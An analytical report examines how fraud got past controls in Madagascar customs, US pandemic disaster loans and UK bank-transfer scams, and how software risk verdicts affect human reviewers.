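A manager who judged inspectors by the tax they collected would have wrongly trusted these same inspectors. The suspect declarations brought in an average of $11,423 each, compared with $10,446 for all declarations, because they covered heavier and more highly taxed goods. Inspectors could earn bonuses of up to $1,000 a quarter for clearing goods quickly, detecting fraud and collecting revenue, and the scheme helped them on two of these three measures.

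Some importers may have known which brokers could arrange an easy inspection. Most used only one broker, but those that used several tended to give their riskiest declarations to the brokers with the most suspect pairings. Chalendard and colleagues could not tell whether these importers knew about the scheme or simply accepted a good price.

### Could the pairings be innocent?

Officially, the port's inspectors did not specialise by product. If they had, an electronics inspector would naturally have seen a lot of a broker who imported electronics. The researchers also compared how the same inspector treated the same narrowly defined product when it came from different brokers. Price corrections were still smaller for the favoured brokers (−0.078, with a standard error of 0.023), although the estimated tax loss was no longer statistically significant. This comparison makes it less likely that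 IT staff were sending goods to inspectors who didn't know how to value them.

Some inspectors and brokers might have met often because they worked on the same days. A second version of the test, which controlled for the day of the week and the type of goods, still marked 10.1% of declarations as suspect.

Honest convenience is harder to rule out. IT staff might have paired brokers with inspectors who knew their paperwork and could clear it quickly. The estimates for speed and fraud hardly changed when the researchers controlled for how many of a broker's declarations the inspector had recently handled. The best argument against convenience is that the leniency over fraud grew with the tax rate, and the estimated effect on fraud findings was close to zero on untaxed goods. That pattern would fit bribery, because a bribe is worth more when the tax is high, whereas familiar paperwork would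 save time at any tax rate.

The port manager's reassignments provide some further evidence. When he moved a declaration from a favoured inspector to one with no special link to the broker, the new inspector was about 10 percentage points more likely to record fraud than inspectors handling similar declarations that the manager did not reassign. He moved only about 0.3% of declarations in this way, so the estimate is imprecise.

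### An outside company takes over

On 18 November 2017, customs handed the assignment of declarations to GasyNet, which used its own software to choose inspectors at random. The suspect pairings almost disappeared. This confirmed that the earlier assignments had not been random, but it is weaker evidence of why, since random assignment would also have broken up pairings made for honest reasons.

About four months later the pairings returned. GasyNet was supposed to receive an automatic notification whenever a broker registered a declaration. The researchers concluded that customs IT staff had found a way to turn the notifications off temporarily, so GasyNet never learned about declarations registered during that time. In the first year of the new system, 1,275 of 17,736 declarations, or 7.2%, bypassed GasyNet in this way. Some came from brokers who filed at the right moment by chance, but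 about 460 went to suspect pairs, and brokers tended to get the same inspectors as before the reform. Convenience seems an unlikely motive for going to this trouble.

The withheld declarations had higher risk scores than those GasyNet assigned and a higher average tax rate (38%, compared with 29%). Yet the customs risk system sent only 4% of them for physical inspection, compared with 17% of the others. The link between a high excess share and fewer fraud findings was also much stronger among the withheld declarations (a difference of −0.370, standard error 0.124).

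GasyNet's random assignments sometimes paired a broker and an inspector unusually often by chance, which allowed the researchers to test whether familiarity alone led to easier treatment. They found no significant effect on clearance time (−0.193, with a standard error of 0.716) or on fraud findings (−0.031, with a standard error of 0.138). An effect on clearance time as large as the one before the reform would probably have been detected, but the estimate for fraud findings is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the earlier one.

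Tax receipts rose in the first months after the reform, but the gain did not last. Valuing the goods at exporters' prices, without correcting for weight, puts the scheme's cost at 2.3% of tax revenue before the reform and 2.6% in the year after it. These rough estimates suggest that the scheme became more selective but no less costly. Before the reform, the suspect declarations would have produced 20% more tax if inspectors had treated them normally. Afterwards, the withheld declarations that went to suspect pairs would have produced 130% more.

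GasyNet identified the withheld declarations by comparing the list of those it had assigned with the list of those that had cleared customs. This simple check could have exposed the new scheme almost immediately if someone had run it from the first day and reported the result outside the IT department. Instead, the manipulation came to light in November 2018, about eight months after the pairings returned.

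Better IT infrastructure eventually ended the steering, according to Chalendard and colleagues, but not all of the wider reforms survived. The World Bank's *Customs Reforms in Madagascar* describes how Toamasina's inspectors signed performance contracts in 2016 that allowed customs to transfer poor performers to less desirable posts. Customs moved six of the 15 inspectors after detecting fraudulent practices, and had to change some performance measures because inspectors were gaming them. The World Bank credits the reforms with doubling customs revenue in four years, but its figures start in 2014, and revenue was already growing by 16% in 2015, before the contracts existed. After a new president took office in 2019, the government replaced the head of customs and weakened the contracts, though key IT staff kept their jobs.

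### Random assignment in Tunisia and Pakistan

Any customs agency could run the pairing test on its own records, but a clean result would not prove that its inspectors were honest. The test works only if brokers care which inspector they get. In Tunisia, an algorithm assigns customs officials at random. Leone, Grubman and Mbarek (2022), in *Corruption Dynamics in International Trade*, recruited 18 traders, who do the work of brokers there, to report on their own shipments. They paid bribes in 57% of the transactions. The average bribe was $719, and the average tax evaded was $1,202. The sample may not be representative, but these traders did not need to choose an official in advance. They also evaded more tax and paid smaller bribes when they had dealt with the official for longer, and even random assignment brings the same people together repeatedly when the staff is small.

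Pakistan tried to prevent such relationships by hiding the officials' identities. Dawn's *FBR foils 'attempt to game faceless assessment system'* (2025) describes how, from December 2024, declarations filed in Karachi went to a central unit for "faceless" assessment. About seven weeks later, the tax authority, the FBR, announced three arrests and said it had suspended the licences of 45 customs agents and suspended one officer for trying to game the system. According to the trade news site customnews.pk, the criminal complaint alleges that an agent set up WhatsApp groups containing the names of officers in the unit and that others collected payments. If so, the agents did not need to influence which officer was assigned, because they could find out afterwards whom to contact.

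People disagree about whether the faceless system works. Rana's *Faceless customs system rollout halted on flaws* (2025) reports that a review committee found that clearance took 57% longer and revenue fell by 2 to 23%. Profit's *Faceless Customs system leads to Rs100 billion revenue loss in three months* reports that an internal audit found discrepancies in 2,530 of 13,140 declarations, but without a comparable audit of the old system, we can't tell whether the new one does better or worse. FBR's *Beneficiaries of Old System Malign Faceless Customs System* disputes some of the reported findings and blames people who profited from the old arrangements.

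A trial registered by Best, Dobermann and Hayat (2026), in *Risk Management Software and Customs Enforcement in Pakistan*, could provide better evidence on how much fraud the risk software misses. It covers about 9,000 declarations and sends a random sample for full inspection, without telling the officers how the software rated each one. The trial could still underestimate fraud if importers can bribe officers not to report what they find.

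## US pandemic disaster loans approved in batches

Unlike a broker in Madagascar, who needed help from inside customs to get a lenient inspector, fraudsters who applied for US pandemic loans in the spring of 2020 didn't need an insider. The Small Business Administration (SBA) told its reviewers to approve some applications that showed signs of identity theft, and it let managers approve others in batches without opening them.

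The COVID-19 Economic Injury Disaster Loan program lent government money directly to small firms, mostly up to $150,000 each. It also gave them advances of up to $10,000 that they did not have to repay. Before the pandemic, the Small Business Administration (SBA) received about 65,000 disaster loan applications of this kind a year. On 31 March 2020 alone it received more than 680,000. By the end of July it had received over 14 million and approved 3.2 million loans worth $169 billion, according to the SBA Office of Inspector General's *Small Business Administration's Initial Disaster Assistance Response to the Coronavirus Pandemic* (2020). In the previous 67 years, SBA had approved a total of $66.7 billion in disaster loans.

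### From application to payment

SBA normally checked a firm's finances against its tax records. The relief law of March 2020 let it rely instead on a credit score and the applicant's own statements, including the date the business began. SBA later said the law had taken away its strongest control, the tax transcripts it got directly from the tax authority. But SBA had stopped asking most businesses for tax returns several days before the law passed.

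A subcontractor, Rapid Financial Services, built the software that triaged the applications. In less than a second, it compared the applicant's identity, email, phone number, bank account and device with commercial databases. It then recommended that SBA decline, review or approve the application. Loan officers reviewed the applications with serious warnings and passed them to a team lead for the final decision. The software sent the rest, which SBA called "clean", straight to a team lead.

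An application could count as clean and still have warnings. *Idle on EIDL Fraud* (2022), a report by congressional staff of the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, describes SBA instructions to accept up to two warnings of the less serious kinds. These included an email address that failed validation, a phone number with no link to the business, and a business registration the software could not confirm. One SBA employee recalled that the batches contained no flagged applications, but the written instructions and the Inspector General's findings contradict this.

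Rapid expected SBA staff to examine applications one at a time, but SBA asked for a function to approve up to 500 at once. In practice, the batches held 25 to 50. The director of SBA's processing centre told the subcommittee that team leads could not open the individual files in a batch.

As many as 1.6 million of the 3.9 million approved applications may have gone through without any employee looking at them. This is an upper limit because it counts every application the software recommended directly to team leads up to June 2021, even though SBA curtailed batch approval in August 2020. SBA approved nearly all of the applications recommended to team leads, but less than half of those the software sent for manual review.

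The SBA normally required two employees to approve each loan. For the pandemic loans, it counted the software as the first reviewer and the team lead as the second. In a letter quoted by POGO, a watchdog group, Jovita Carranza, who ran the agency, wrote that all loan decisions "are ultimately made by people". A team lead did approve every batch, but team leads could not catch what the software missed in files they could not open.

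### Warnings that reviewers had to approve

Applications with serious warnings did reach a loan officer, but SBA's instructions to officers could make the warnings worthless. In its guide of 15 May 2020, SBA told officers to approve applicants who had failed online identity verification, and those where an owner's details were inconsistent, for example because a database listed the person as dead. By 12 June, SBA had changed the guide to require an identity document in such cases. It had approved more than 1.3 million loans by then, worth over $90 billion, though most of them may not have carried these warnings.

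Officers were expected to decide four applications an hour and team leads 10 to 12. Many were new, because the disaster office grew from about 3,500 employees and contractors in late March to more than 9,100 by the end of July. A contract reviewer told the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis that early training sessions lasted hours and rarely, if ever, mentioned fraud.

The check on bank accounts had two further gaps. Rapid estimated that 40% of banks collected too little customer information for its software to verify an account. Applicants could also change the account after the check and before the payment. Twenty-two applications sent from the same internet address listed farms in six states as the applicants. Thirteen of them originally listed different bank accounts, but somebody replaced these with accounts at three other banks before SBA paid, and SBA sent $1.9 million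 to the new accounts. Traffickers at Rotterdam exploited a similar gap when they moved cocaine into containers that customs had already released.

### Trying again until one passed

A fraudster could apply many times and learn what passed. One applicant filed 38 applications, and the software flagged them as duplicates or potential fraud. Different loan officers reviewed some of them, and at least two applications were approved, for a total of $384,600.

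Two approvals in 38 is a success rate of only about 5%. But if each attempt has an independent 5% chance, the probability of at least one approval is

$$1 - 0.95^{38} \approx 86\%$$

Repeated applications helped the criminal, unlike a launderer's repeated deposits, because a refused applicant lost almost nothing and one approved loan made up for all the refusals. SBA could have removed this advantage by assigning all of an applicant's related files to the same officer and blocking the rest once one was confirmed as fraudulent.

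Other groups reused a template. Someone at one IP address filed 62 applications, each for a different supposed farm or business, across 22 states, then another 68 in August and September. SBA approved 13 of them. Some applicants varied one email address slightly so that it looked like several. The software was supposed to link such applications, but its duplicate check did not always work, and some copies may have entered the batches unflagged.

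SBA also let applicants try again after a failed check. In June 2020 it began emailing more than 2 million people whose grants it had held back because it could not validate their business or bank details, inviting them to correct the information. More than 338,000 businesses then passed and received over $1 billion, while more than 761,000 second attempts failed. SBA had good reason to send the emails, because many honest owners had mistyped a number or given a personal account. But fraudsters who received them also learned that their details had failed and got another try.

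The Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis analysed all 117 federal prosecutions for fraud against the program up to May 2022. About half involved fictitious or inactive businesses, and 22% involved stolen identities. In 10%, a central group collected personal details from many people and filed dozens or hundreds of applications. These rings are the best evidence of organised copying. Audits that look for details shared between applications would miss strangers who followed the same instructions from their own computers.

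Insiders helped with some of the fraud. The SBA dismissed staff who had approved loans to themselves or improperly influenced approvals, and two large banks fired hundreds of employees over schemes against the program.

### The dispute over how much was fraud

For its 2020 report, SBA OIG searched the approved loans for signs of fraud. The groups in this table overlap, so their totals cannot be added together.

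| Sign of possible fraud | Loans by 31 July 2020 | Value by 31 July | Value by 30 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same internet address as another loan | 977,086 | $62.7 billion | $73.0 billion |
| Same email address | 319,936 | $26.7 billion | $29.9 billion |
| Same business address | 260,109 | $15.4 billion | $18.2 billion |
| Bank account changed after application | 281,414 | $14.3 billion | $16.5 billion |
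| Same bank account | 16,015 | $0.9 billion | $1.5 billion |

SBA rejected the findings. It investigated the ten IP addresses with the most loans and traced nine to law firms, accountants, a bank branch and others who had applied on behalf of clients. The tenth, with 245 loans, was the Wi-Fi of a religious or cultural centre in Brooklyn. SBA also said that drivers for taxi, ride-sharing and delivery companies had filed more than 82% of the applications with duplicate business addresses, often giving the company's headquarters as their business address. The Inspector General had not reviewed the loans one by one, and SBA argued that nobody could measure fraud without doing so.

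These are good reasons not to treat every duplicate as fraud, but they are much weaker evidence about the total. The ten internet addresses account for 1,541 loans, or 0.16% of the loans in that group, and they are the addresses most likely to be explained by an accountant or a community centre. The average address in the group had three or four loans. SBA offered no comparable check of those, although checking a random sample of a few hundred would have done much to settle the argument.

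The Inspector General's estimate of potential fraud in the disaster loan program later rose from $86 billion (Fortune, 2023) to more than $136 billion, about a third of everything the program approved. The Inspector General gave the higher figure in testimony to Congress in July 2023 (Ware, 2023). Adding $64 billion from the Paycheck Protection Program, which made pandemic loans through banks, brought the total to over $200 billion. The Associated Press estimated $280 billion, but its figure also covered unemployment benefits. The Inspector General inferred potential fraud from patterns in the data, investigations and earlier audits, and the true amount could be tens of billions of dollars lower.

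SBA also pointed out that its controls had helped reject 5.1 million applications and withhold almost $184 billion. These figures don't measure fraud prevented, because they include applications from honest people who made mistakes and may count the same fraudster many times.

### Would checking have taken too long?

SBA had to pay firms quickly because more were closing every day. Its old application portal crashed, once for more than six hours, and it had no money left from mid-April until Congress approved more. Even with batch approval, borrowers waited 49 days on average. The House Committee on Small Business partly blamed Congress for favouring fast payment without appreciating the risk of fraud.

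Fully reviewing the batches would have taken 400,000 hours, at 15 minutes for each of the 1.6 million applications. Two thousand people working on nothing else for six productive hours a day would have needed 33 working days. In late April the whole disaster office had about 3,700 employees and contractors, some of whom were answering phones. The subcommittee's staff worked for a Democratic majority and blamed the Trump administration for the losses. Even so, the subcommittee accepted that SBA's use of automated checks for speed could be defensible.

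Several other checks would have taken almost no time. The law excluded businesses that started after 31 January 2020, and SBA OIG (2025) identified applications on which the applicants themselves had entered a later start date. Software can compare two dates instantly and recheck a bank account whenever an applicant changes it. SBA and Rapid added the bank account recheck in mid-August 2020, within about a week of the Inspector General's briefing, and repaired the duplicate check at about the same time. Asking for an identity document would have delayed only applicants whose identity was already in doubt.

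Random checks would also have taken little staff time. A team of 30 could have reviewed a 1% sample of the batched applications, about 16,000, in about 22 working days. If just 5% of the loans were fraudulent, the sample would have contained about 800 of them. Unlike money laundering at a bank, fraud in this program was so common that a small sample would have revealed it in the spring. SBA did not cut back batch approval until 10 August, after the Inspector General's warnings. By then it had approved 3.3 million of the eventual 3.9 million loans.

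### What the later controls achieved

From August 2020, SBA required staff to resolve every warning before approving a loan. In early 2021 it resumed using tax transcripts and began checking applicants against the Treasury's Do Not Pay list of people and firms that may be ineligible for federal money. SBA's *Protecting the Integrity of the Pandemic Relief Programs* (2023) credits the controls added since January 2021 with reducing the potential for fraud.

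The Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis drew a similar conclusion from the prosecutions, since nearly 95% of them concerned applications filed between late March and August 2020. But about 85% of the program's loans date from the same months, and prosecutors had less time to bring cases over later frauds. The prosecutions therefore show at most a modest difference between the two periods. The value of the suspicious groups in the table also kept growing after the August changes. However, part of that increase came before 10 August, and some older loans joined a group only when a second application matched them.

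Small audits suggest that staff did not always apply the new controls. In a 2022 follow-up, SBA OIG reviewed ten payments approved after the transcript rule took effect and concluded that SBA should not have approved four of them, worth $838,000. In a wider sample of 40 payments, ten showed signs of fraud. SBA had approved all ten without first obtaining a transcript, two of them after the rule took effect. In 2025, GAO cited an audit that found SBA had paid applicants on the Do Not Pay list without enough evidence to justify doing so.

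A simpler control has a better record. SBA now checks applicants for ordinary disaster loans against pandemic borrowers it has already flagged for suspected fraud. According to SBA OIG (2024), SBA declined 5,625 applications because of this check but approved 188 flagged loans worth $8.1 million. The check therefore stopped about 97% of the matches. It works only on people SBA already suspects, so it would have caught few of the first applicants in 2020.

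### Recoveries and prosecutions

Banks noticed some of the fraud when the money arrived in their customers' accounts. By July 2023 they had returned more than $8 billion, and borrowers had returned another $20 billion, according to Ware. Some of those borrowers were probably honest firms that no longer needed the loan, so the $28 billion is not all recovered fraud.

Courts have dealt with only a small part of the suspected fraud. GAO reported in May 2023 that SBA had referred over 669,000 potentially fraudulent loans from the two pandemic programs to the Inspector General. Two months later, Ware counted 553 convictions. One conviction can cover many loans, but most of the referred loans will probably never lead to a trial. Cases that do go to trial often involve many copied applications. Coleman Report's *SBA Hot Topic Tuesday* describes a Pennsylvania father and son whose scheme obtained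 about $11.5 million from the two programs through more than 120 applications. Four co-conspirators received prison sentences totalling 22 years.

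## Bank-transfer scams in which the victim is coached to answer the bank

In authorised push payment (APP) fraud, criminals deceive the real account holder into sending them money, so checking the customer's identity does not help. The bank may still find the payment odd and ask about it, so some criminals coach the victim beforehand to give false answers.

The *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the British banking trade association, records 248,070 cases in 2025. Victims lost £576.4 million and got back 61% of it. Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) reports 138,345 cases in the first half of 2026, up 25% on a year earlier, and losses of £316 million, up 22%.

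Since October 2024, banks and other payment firms have had to refund most victims of scams that use ordinary UK transfers, up to £85,000 per claim. According to the Payment Systems Regulator (2026), which introduced the rule, firms refunded 88% of the money lost in qualifying cases over the first 18 months. UK Finance reports a lower percentage, partly because its figure also covers international payments and larger businesses.

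### How the payment gets through

Suppose a retired teacher meets an adviser online who promises a good return, and she sends £9,000 to an account she has never paid before. She uses her own phone and password, so the checks that catch a thief with stolen login details find nothing wrong. The software has to score the payment on other evidence, such as the amount, the new recipient and anything the bank knows about the recipient's account.

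If the score is high, the app shows a warning and may ask what the payment is for. If she continues, the bank can hold the payment while a reviewer calls her. She gives the harmless explanation that the adviser prepared, and the reviewer releases the money. It usually arrives within seconds, and the criminals move it on. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the regulator commissioned, found that victims' banks recovered only 16% of the money in claims that qualified for a refund.

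British banks also compare the name the customer types with the name on the receiving account. The check helps against a criminal who pretends that an account belongs to the customer's solicitor. It does little when the customer intends to pay the criminal's company and types its correct name.

Once a bank releases one payment, later payments to the same recipient can look normal, even if the bank never formally approved the recipient. According to UK Finance, investment scams often start with small payments, which makes the larger ones that follow harder to detect. A romance scam, in which the criminal pretends to be in a relationship with the victim, involves 9.7 payments on average.

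### What coaching does to the bank's questions

In an invented example, the software flags 1,000 payments, of which 100 are scams. Reviewers call every customer and stop the payment if an answer worries them.

| Invented example | Victims not coached | Victims coached |
|---|---|---|
| Victims who give a worrying answer | 80% | 5% |
| Honest customers who give a worrying answer | 5% | 5% |
| Scams stopped | 80 | 5 |
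| Honest payments stopped | 45 | 45 |
| Scams among the released payments | 20 of 875 (2.3%) | 95 of 950 (10%) |

Ten percent of the flagged payments are scams. A reassuring answer on the reviewer's call lowers the chance that a payment is a scam to 2.3% if victims haven't been coached, but leaves it at 10% if they have, because coached victims answer the same way as honest customers. A reviewer who still trusts reassuring answers will release 95 of the 100 scams that the software correctly flagged.

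Criminals can also give the victim a reason to lie. UK Finance describes scammers who pose as police officers and ask the victim to join an undercover investigation into fraud at a bank branch. A victim who believes this may feel justified in lying to bank staff, since the employee asking the questions could be a suspect.

Some victims remain deceived even when they deal with bank staff in person. In 2025, victims made 5,289 fraudulent payments in branches, worth £35.8 million. These averaged about £6,800, compared with about £740 for payments from banking apps. The figures do not show how many of these customers were questioned by staff or how many gave false answers.

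### Which scams are growing

This table uses UK Finance's figures for 2025. The averages are calculated from its totals. Each case is one account, so a victim who paid from two accounts counts twice.

| Type of scam | Cases | Lost (£ million) | Average loss | Payments per case | Share returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goods or services that never arrive | 175,809 | 118.1 | £670 | 1.5 | 78% |
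| Investment | 14,893 | 221.5 | £14,900 | 3.8 | 48% |
| Romance | 6,335 | 39.2 | £6,200 | 9.7 | 67% |
| Advance fee | 24,080 | 58.4 | £2,400 | 3.5 | 60% |
| Criminal poses as bank or police | 6,016 | 55.5 | £9,200 | 3.2 | 80% |
| Criminal poses as another organisation | 18,435 | 36.9 | £2,000 | 1.7 | 80% |
| False invoice or changed bank details | 2,305 | 41.3 | £17,900 | 1.6 | 48% |
| Criminal poses as the victim's boss | 197 | 5.6 | £28,400 | 1.3 | 20% |

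Losses from the first four types, in which the victim means to pay the person who receives the money, rose 35% from 2024 to 2025. The other four types' share of losses has fallen from over half in 2020 to just under a quarter. This shift is a problem for banks that rely on warnings, because UK Finance says people who believe in an investment are likely to pay despite a warning. Coaching should also work best in long scams, where the criminal has weeks to win the victim's trust.

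UK Finance's figures do not show how much of the growth involved artificial intelligence, because its categories do not record whether a criminal used it. City AM's *Fraud losses surge as scammers use AI to manipulate victims* links the large share of scams that begin online to criminals' use of AI. In a foreword to the UK Finance report, BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin, which sell fraud-detection software, say that criminals use AI to write convincing impersonation scams and get past identity checks with faked video. Neither the article nor the foreword measures how much money victims lose to scams that use AI.

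Losses to scammers posing as the bank or police fell by 18% in 2025, and losses to those posing as other organisations fell by 1%. This suggests that cloned voices were not behind the rise, since they should have increased losses most in scams where the criminal pretends to be someone else. AI could still be helping with investment and romance scams, which require long conversations with many victims. It could also produce a contract or invoice for a coached customer to show the bank, which would make documents less useful as proof that a payment is genuine.

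### Do warnings, calls and police visits work?

Losses to scams in which the criminal poses as the bank or police fell from £137.3 million in 2021 to £55.5 million in 2025. UK Finance thinks warnings and publicity probably explain the fall. This is plausible, because customers can learn from a warning that their bank will never ask them to move money to a "safe account". But over the same years more banks began checking recipients' names, and some criminals may have switched to investment scams.

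Frontier Economics' evaluation is more careful, though it covers several measures together. Under the refund rule, the sending and receiving banks each pay half of the refund. Banks responded with better monitoring software, more targeted warnings and specialist teams who talk to customers in risky cases, which the banks call "breaking the spell". Monthly losses were about 21% lower after the rule took effect than in 2023, equivalent to £73 million a year. The estimate uses data from 19 firms that handle 95% of Faster Payments, the main UK system for instant transfers, and adjusts for the summer peak in scams.

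The rule applied to all firms at once, so Frontier had no control group. Frontier notes that losses fell most at the firms with the highest fraud rates beforehand, which had the most room to improve. That supports its conclusion, but losses would also have fallen most at those firms if they had had an unusually bad 2023. Even if the rule caused the whole fall, the estimate does not measure how much of it came from calling customers.

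UK Finance objected that its own figures show losses rising by 19% in 2025. They disagree largely because Frontier counts a scam when the victim pays, while UK Finance counts it when the bank closes the claim, which may be years later for an investment scam. To make its comparison fair, Frontier included only scams that victims reported within six months. This excludes the victims who trusted the criminal longest, on whom coaching probably works best.

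The 2026 figures cast doubt on whether the fall has lasted. About 69% of the cases in the first half of the year involved goods or services that never arrived. Victims usually notice this quickly, so late reporting is unlikely to explain a 25% rise in total cases. Some fraud may also have moved to international payments, which the refund rule does not cover. Frontier estimates that consumers' losses on these payments rose by £39 million between 2023 and 2025.

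Branch staff can also call the police under the Banking Protocol. They made 12,034 emergency calls in 2025, which UK Finance says saved customers £58.8 million, or about £4,900 per call. In one case, two customers had paid a roofing company £16,000 for work on their gutters and came back to the branch after the company demanded another £15,000. Police arrested the roofers, who had followed the customers in a van and were waiting outside.

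In that case, the police could act whatever the customers said, because the suspects were at the door. An investment scammer may be abroad, in which case an officer has to persuade the victim, much as the bank did. UK Finance does not compare these customers with similar ones for whom nobody called the police, so the £58.8 million is not a measured effect of calling them. Some customers would have changed their minds anyway, and others may have gone home and paid from their phones.

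Banks are well placed to test which warnings and calls work best. They could randomly assign each flagged customer a type of warning or call, then compare how many in each group later report a scam. Victims usually complain eventually, so banks would learn about many of the payments they wrongly released.

### The power to hold a payment

Delaying a payment might work when questioning the victim fails, because it gives the victim time to think and the bank time to investigate the recipient. UK banks previously had to make or refuse a payment by the end of the next business day. Since 30 October 2024, they have been able to take up to 72 hours longer if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. The government wanted to give them time to investigate complex cases while disrupting as few legitimate payments as possible.

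Frontier found that some firms had introduced payment delays since 2023, but this is little help in estimating how often they use the new power or how many scams it stops. One firm began holding risky payments as part of a program that also included new software and warnings, and its losses were about 50% below forecast. This is weak evidence that the holds worked, since the software and warnings may also have reduced losses and the forecast may have been too pessimistic.

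A three-day delay may also be too short. A victim who has trusted the scammer for months can wait three more days, and a scammer who knows that banks can hold payments can tell the victim to expect a delay.

### How far should staff press a customer who insists?

The argument for letting the customer pay is that the money belongs to the customer. In *Philipp v Barclays Bank* (2023), the UK Supreme Court considered the case of a woman who had sent £700,000 abroad after criminals convinced her and her husband that they were helping an official investigation. The court held that a bank must carry out a customer's valid instruction promptly, and that it is not the bank's job to judge whether the payment is wise. Staff who press customers hard will also often be wrong to suspect a scam. In the invented example, holding every flagged payment would delay nine honest customers for each victim, and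 the delay could make one of them miss the deadline for buying a house.

But a deceived customer is not really choosing what the payment will do. Banks also bear part of the loss when they refund victims, so they have a direct interest in stopping the payment. TD's sales staff had the opposite incentive, because the jewellery companies' cash was profitable.

Whether a hold is worthwhile depends on the scam. Suppose that holding a payment ends the scam for one victim in five and saves the average loss. With nine honest customers held for each victim, holding every flagged investment payment would be worthwhile if the delay cost an honest customer less than about £330:

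$$\frac{0.2 \times £14{,}900}{9} \approx £330$$

For online purchases the figure is only about £15, so banks have a much stronger case for insisting on a long conversation about an investment than about an online purchase. Frontier found that the extra checks fell mainly on riskier payments, such as those to cryptocurrency exchanges, and found little evidence of serious harm to other customers. Use of Faster Payments kept growing.

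A second dispute is about who should pay when the customer ignored the warnings. Banks may refuse a refund if the customer did not take enough care, unless the customer was vulnerable. The Payment Systems Regulator says they rejected 3% of claims for this reason, but Frontier found that one firm did so in more than 25% of cases, while others never did. Refusing refunds may encourage customers to be honest with their bank. But it also punishes victims for telling lies that were part of the fraud, and it lets a bank use warnings to protect itself from claims even if the warnings stop few scams.

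Banks could avoid some of these arguments by relying less on what the customer tells them. The receiving bank may know that the payee's account opened last week and has been taking money from strangers. Mobile networks have begun sending banks live signals to help them spot scams, and a scammer would find it hard to hide evidence of a long phone call during a transfer by coaching the customer. When a customer reports a scam, the bank can review the recorded call to find out which reassuring answers were false.

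## What reviewers do when software has already given a verdict

NatWest's investigators closed warnings partly because a relationship manager vouched for the customer. A software verdict can sway reviewers in a similar way, and researchers have tested how strongly it affects fraud analysts, airport screeners and students.

A low-risk verdict usually means that nobody opens the case, as with most transactions at TD Bank. If a reviewer does open it, the verdict may lead them to read it less carefully. They may also notice something odd but not report it. Most of the experiments measure how carefully people look, and a few offer some evidence on unreported doubts. None can measure what happens to unopened cases, because those have no reviewer.

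### Fraud analysts with and without a risk score

In *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021), three professional fraud analysts reviewed real transactions from an online retailer. They first saw only the details of each transaction, then the details with the software's risk score, and finally both with an explanation of the score. The explanation listed the six features that had moved the score most, according to one of three common methods (LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter).

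*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment with the same analysts but on transactions they had not seen. Half of the transactions in the original experiment were fraudulent. In the new one, 15% were, as in the cases these analysts review at work, and the analysts could escalate a case to a senior colleague. The new experiment also included meaningless explanations, made of random features or irrelevant ones such as the seconds on the time stamp.

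| What the analysts saw | Accuracy | Fraud caught | Seconds per case | Escalated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jesus and colleagues: details only | 62.0% | 35.9% | 60 | No such option |
| With score | 51.0% | 25.0% | 45 | No such option |
| With score and explanation | 56.5–59.7% | 25.6–31.1% | 43–50 | No such option |
| Amarasinghe and colleagues: details only | 76.6% | 48.6% | 79 | 5.9% |
| With score | 82.2% | 49.3% | 51 | 2.2% |
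| With score and explanation | 80.9–83.2% | 38.4–40.5% | 58–67 | 2.6–3.2% |
| With score and meaningless explanation | 81.2–82.7% | 29.9–38.7% | 56–62 | 1.2–1.6% |

The score made analysts faster in both experiments, but it lowered their accuracy in one and raised it in the other. The drop is fairly weak evidence of harm, since it was significant only by a lenient standard (p = 0.08). Analysts caught about half of the fraud with or without the score, so the rise came from rejecting fewer honest customers. Accuracy is also a poor measure when fraud is rare. An analyst who approved every transaction in the second experiment would have been right 85% of the time, which is higher than the accuracy in any row of the table.

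Explanations slowed the analysts in the second experiment and did not improve their decisions. The share of fraud they caught fell by about ten percentage points, but this could be chance, because each condition contained only about 75 frauds. Yet the analysts said they were sure of more of their decisions: 12% without the score, 24% with it, and 27 to 36% when they also had a genuine explanation.

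The fall in escalations, from 5.9% to 2.2%, is the closest either experiment comes to measuring doubts that reviewers keep to themselves. The fall may have been harmless, because the analysts caught no less fraud. But seeing the score could also have led them to dismiss some doubts that a senior colleague should have looked into, and the experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities.

Both experiments had only three analysts, who went through the stages in a fixed order, so practice or tiredness may explain some of the differences. More importantly, the analysts reviewed transactions that scored between 500 and 617 out of 1,000, where the software's score was inconclusive, so none of them was reacting to a clear low-risk verdict. The retailer automatically approved the 82.1% of its transactions that scored below 500.

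*Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection* (2026), a study of investment advice, offers more recent evidence on unspoken doubts. Human advisers failed to give or keep up a warning in 16 to 26% of high-risk cases, while seven AI models almost always warned. Pressure from an investor who wanted the deal to be sound made no significant difference to the human advisers. The study doesn't show how many of these advisers had noticed the fraud, and they had no software verdict to defer to.

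### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this bias leads people to follow a system's wrong advice and to overlook problems the system fails to flag. The report cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as coming from AI. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if the correction took extra effort or if they had a favourable view of AI.

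Bank analysts also have less work to do when they judge an alert low-risk. They can clear it with a short note, but have to investigate and write a full report to escalate it.

Professionals may be less prone to the bias than these experiments suggest. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine studies and none in four others. Many of the nine recruited paid online workers for tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The evidence was much weaker or absent when experts did a task from their own job. The survey suggests that the online workers may have had little incentive to check the AI properly. Rabobank's analysts were professionals, but their daily target for clearing alerts created a similar incentive problem.

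Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, tested 112 professional airport screeners and analysed the results of 99. The screeners looked for bombs, guns and knives in X-ray images of bags, while simulated software drew a red frame around possible explosives. The software framed 75% of the bombs. The screeners found 90 to 93% of all the bombs, so they must have found at least 60% of those the software had missed. They did not treat a missing frame as proof that a bag was safe. But every screener had the software, so we don't know whether they would have found more without it.

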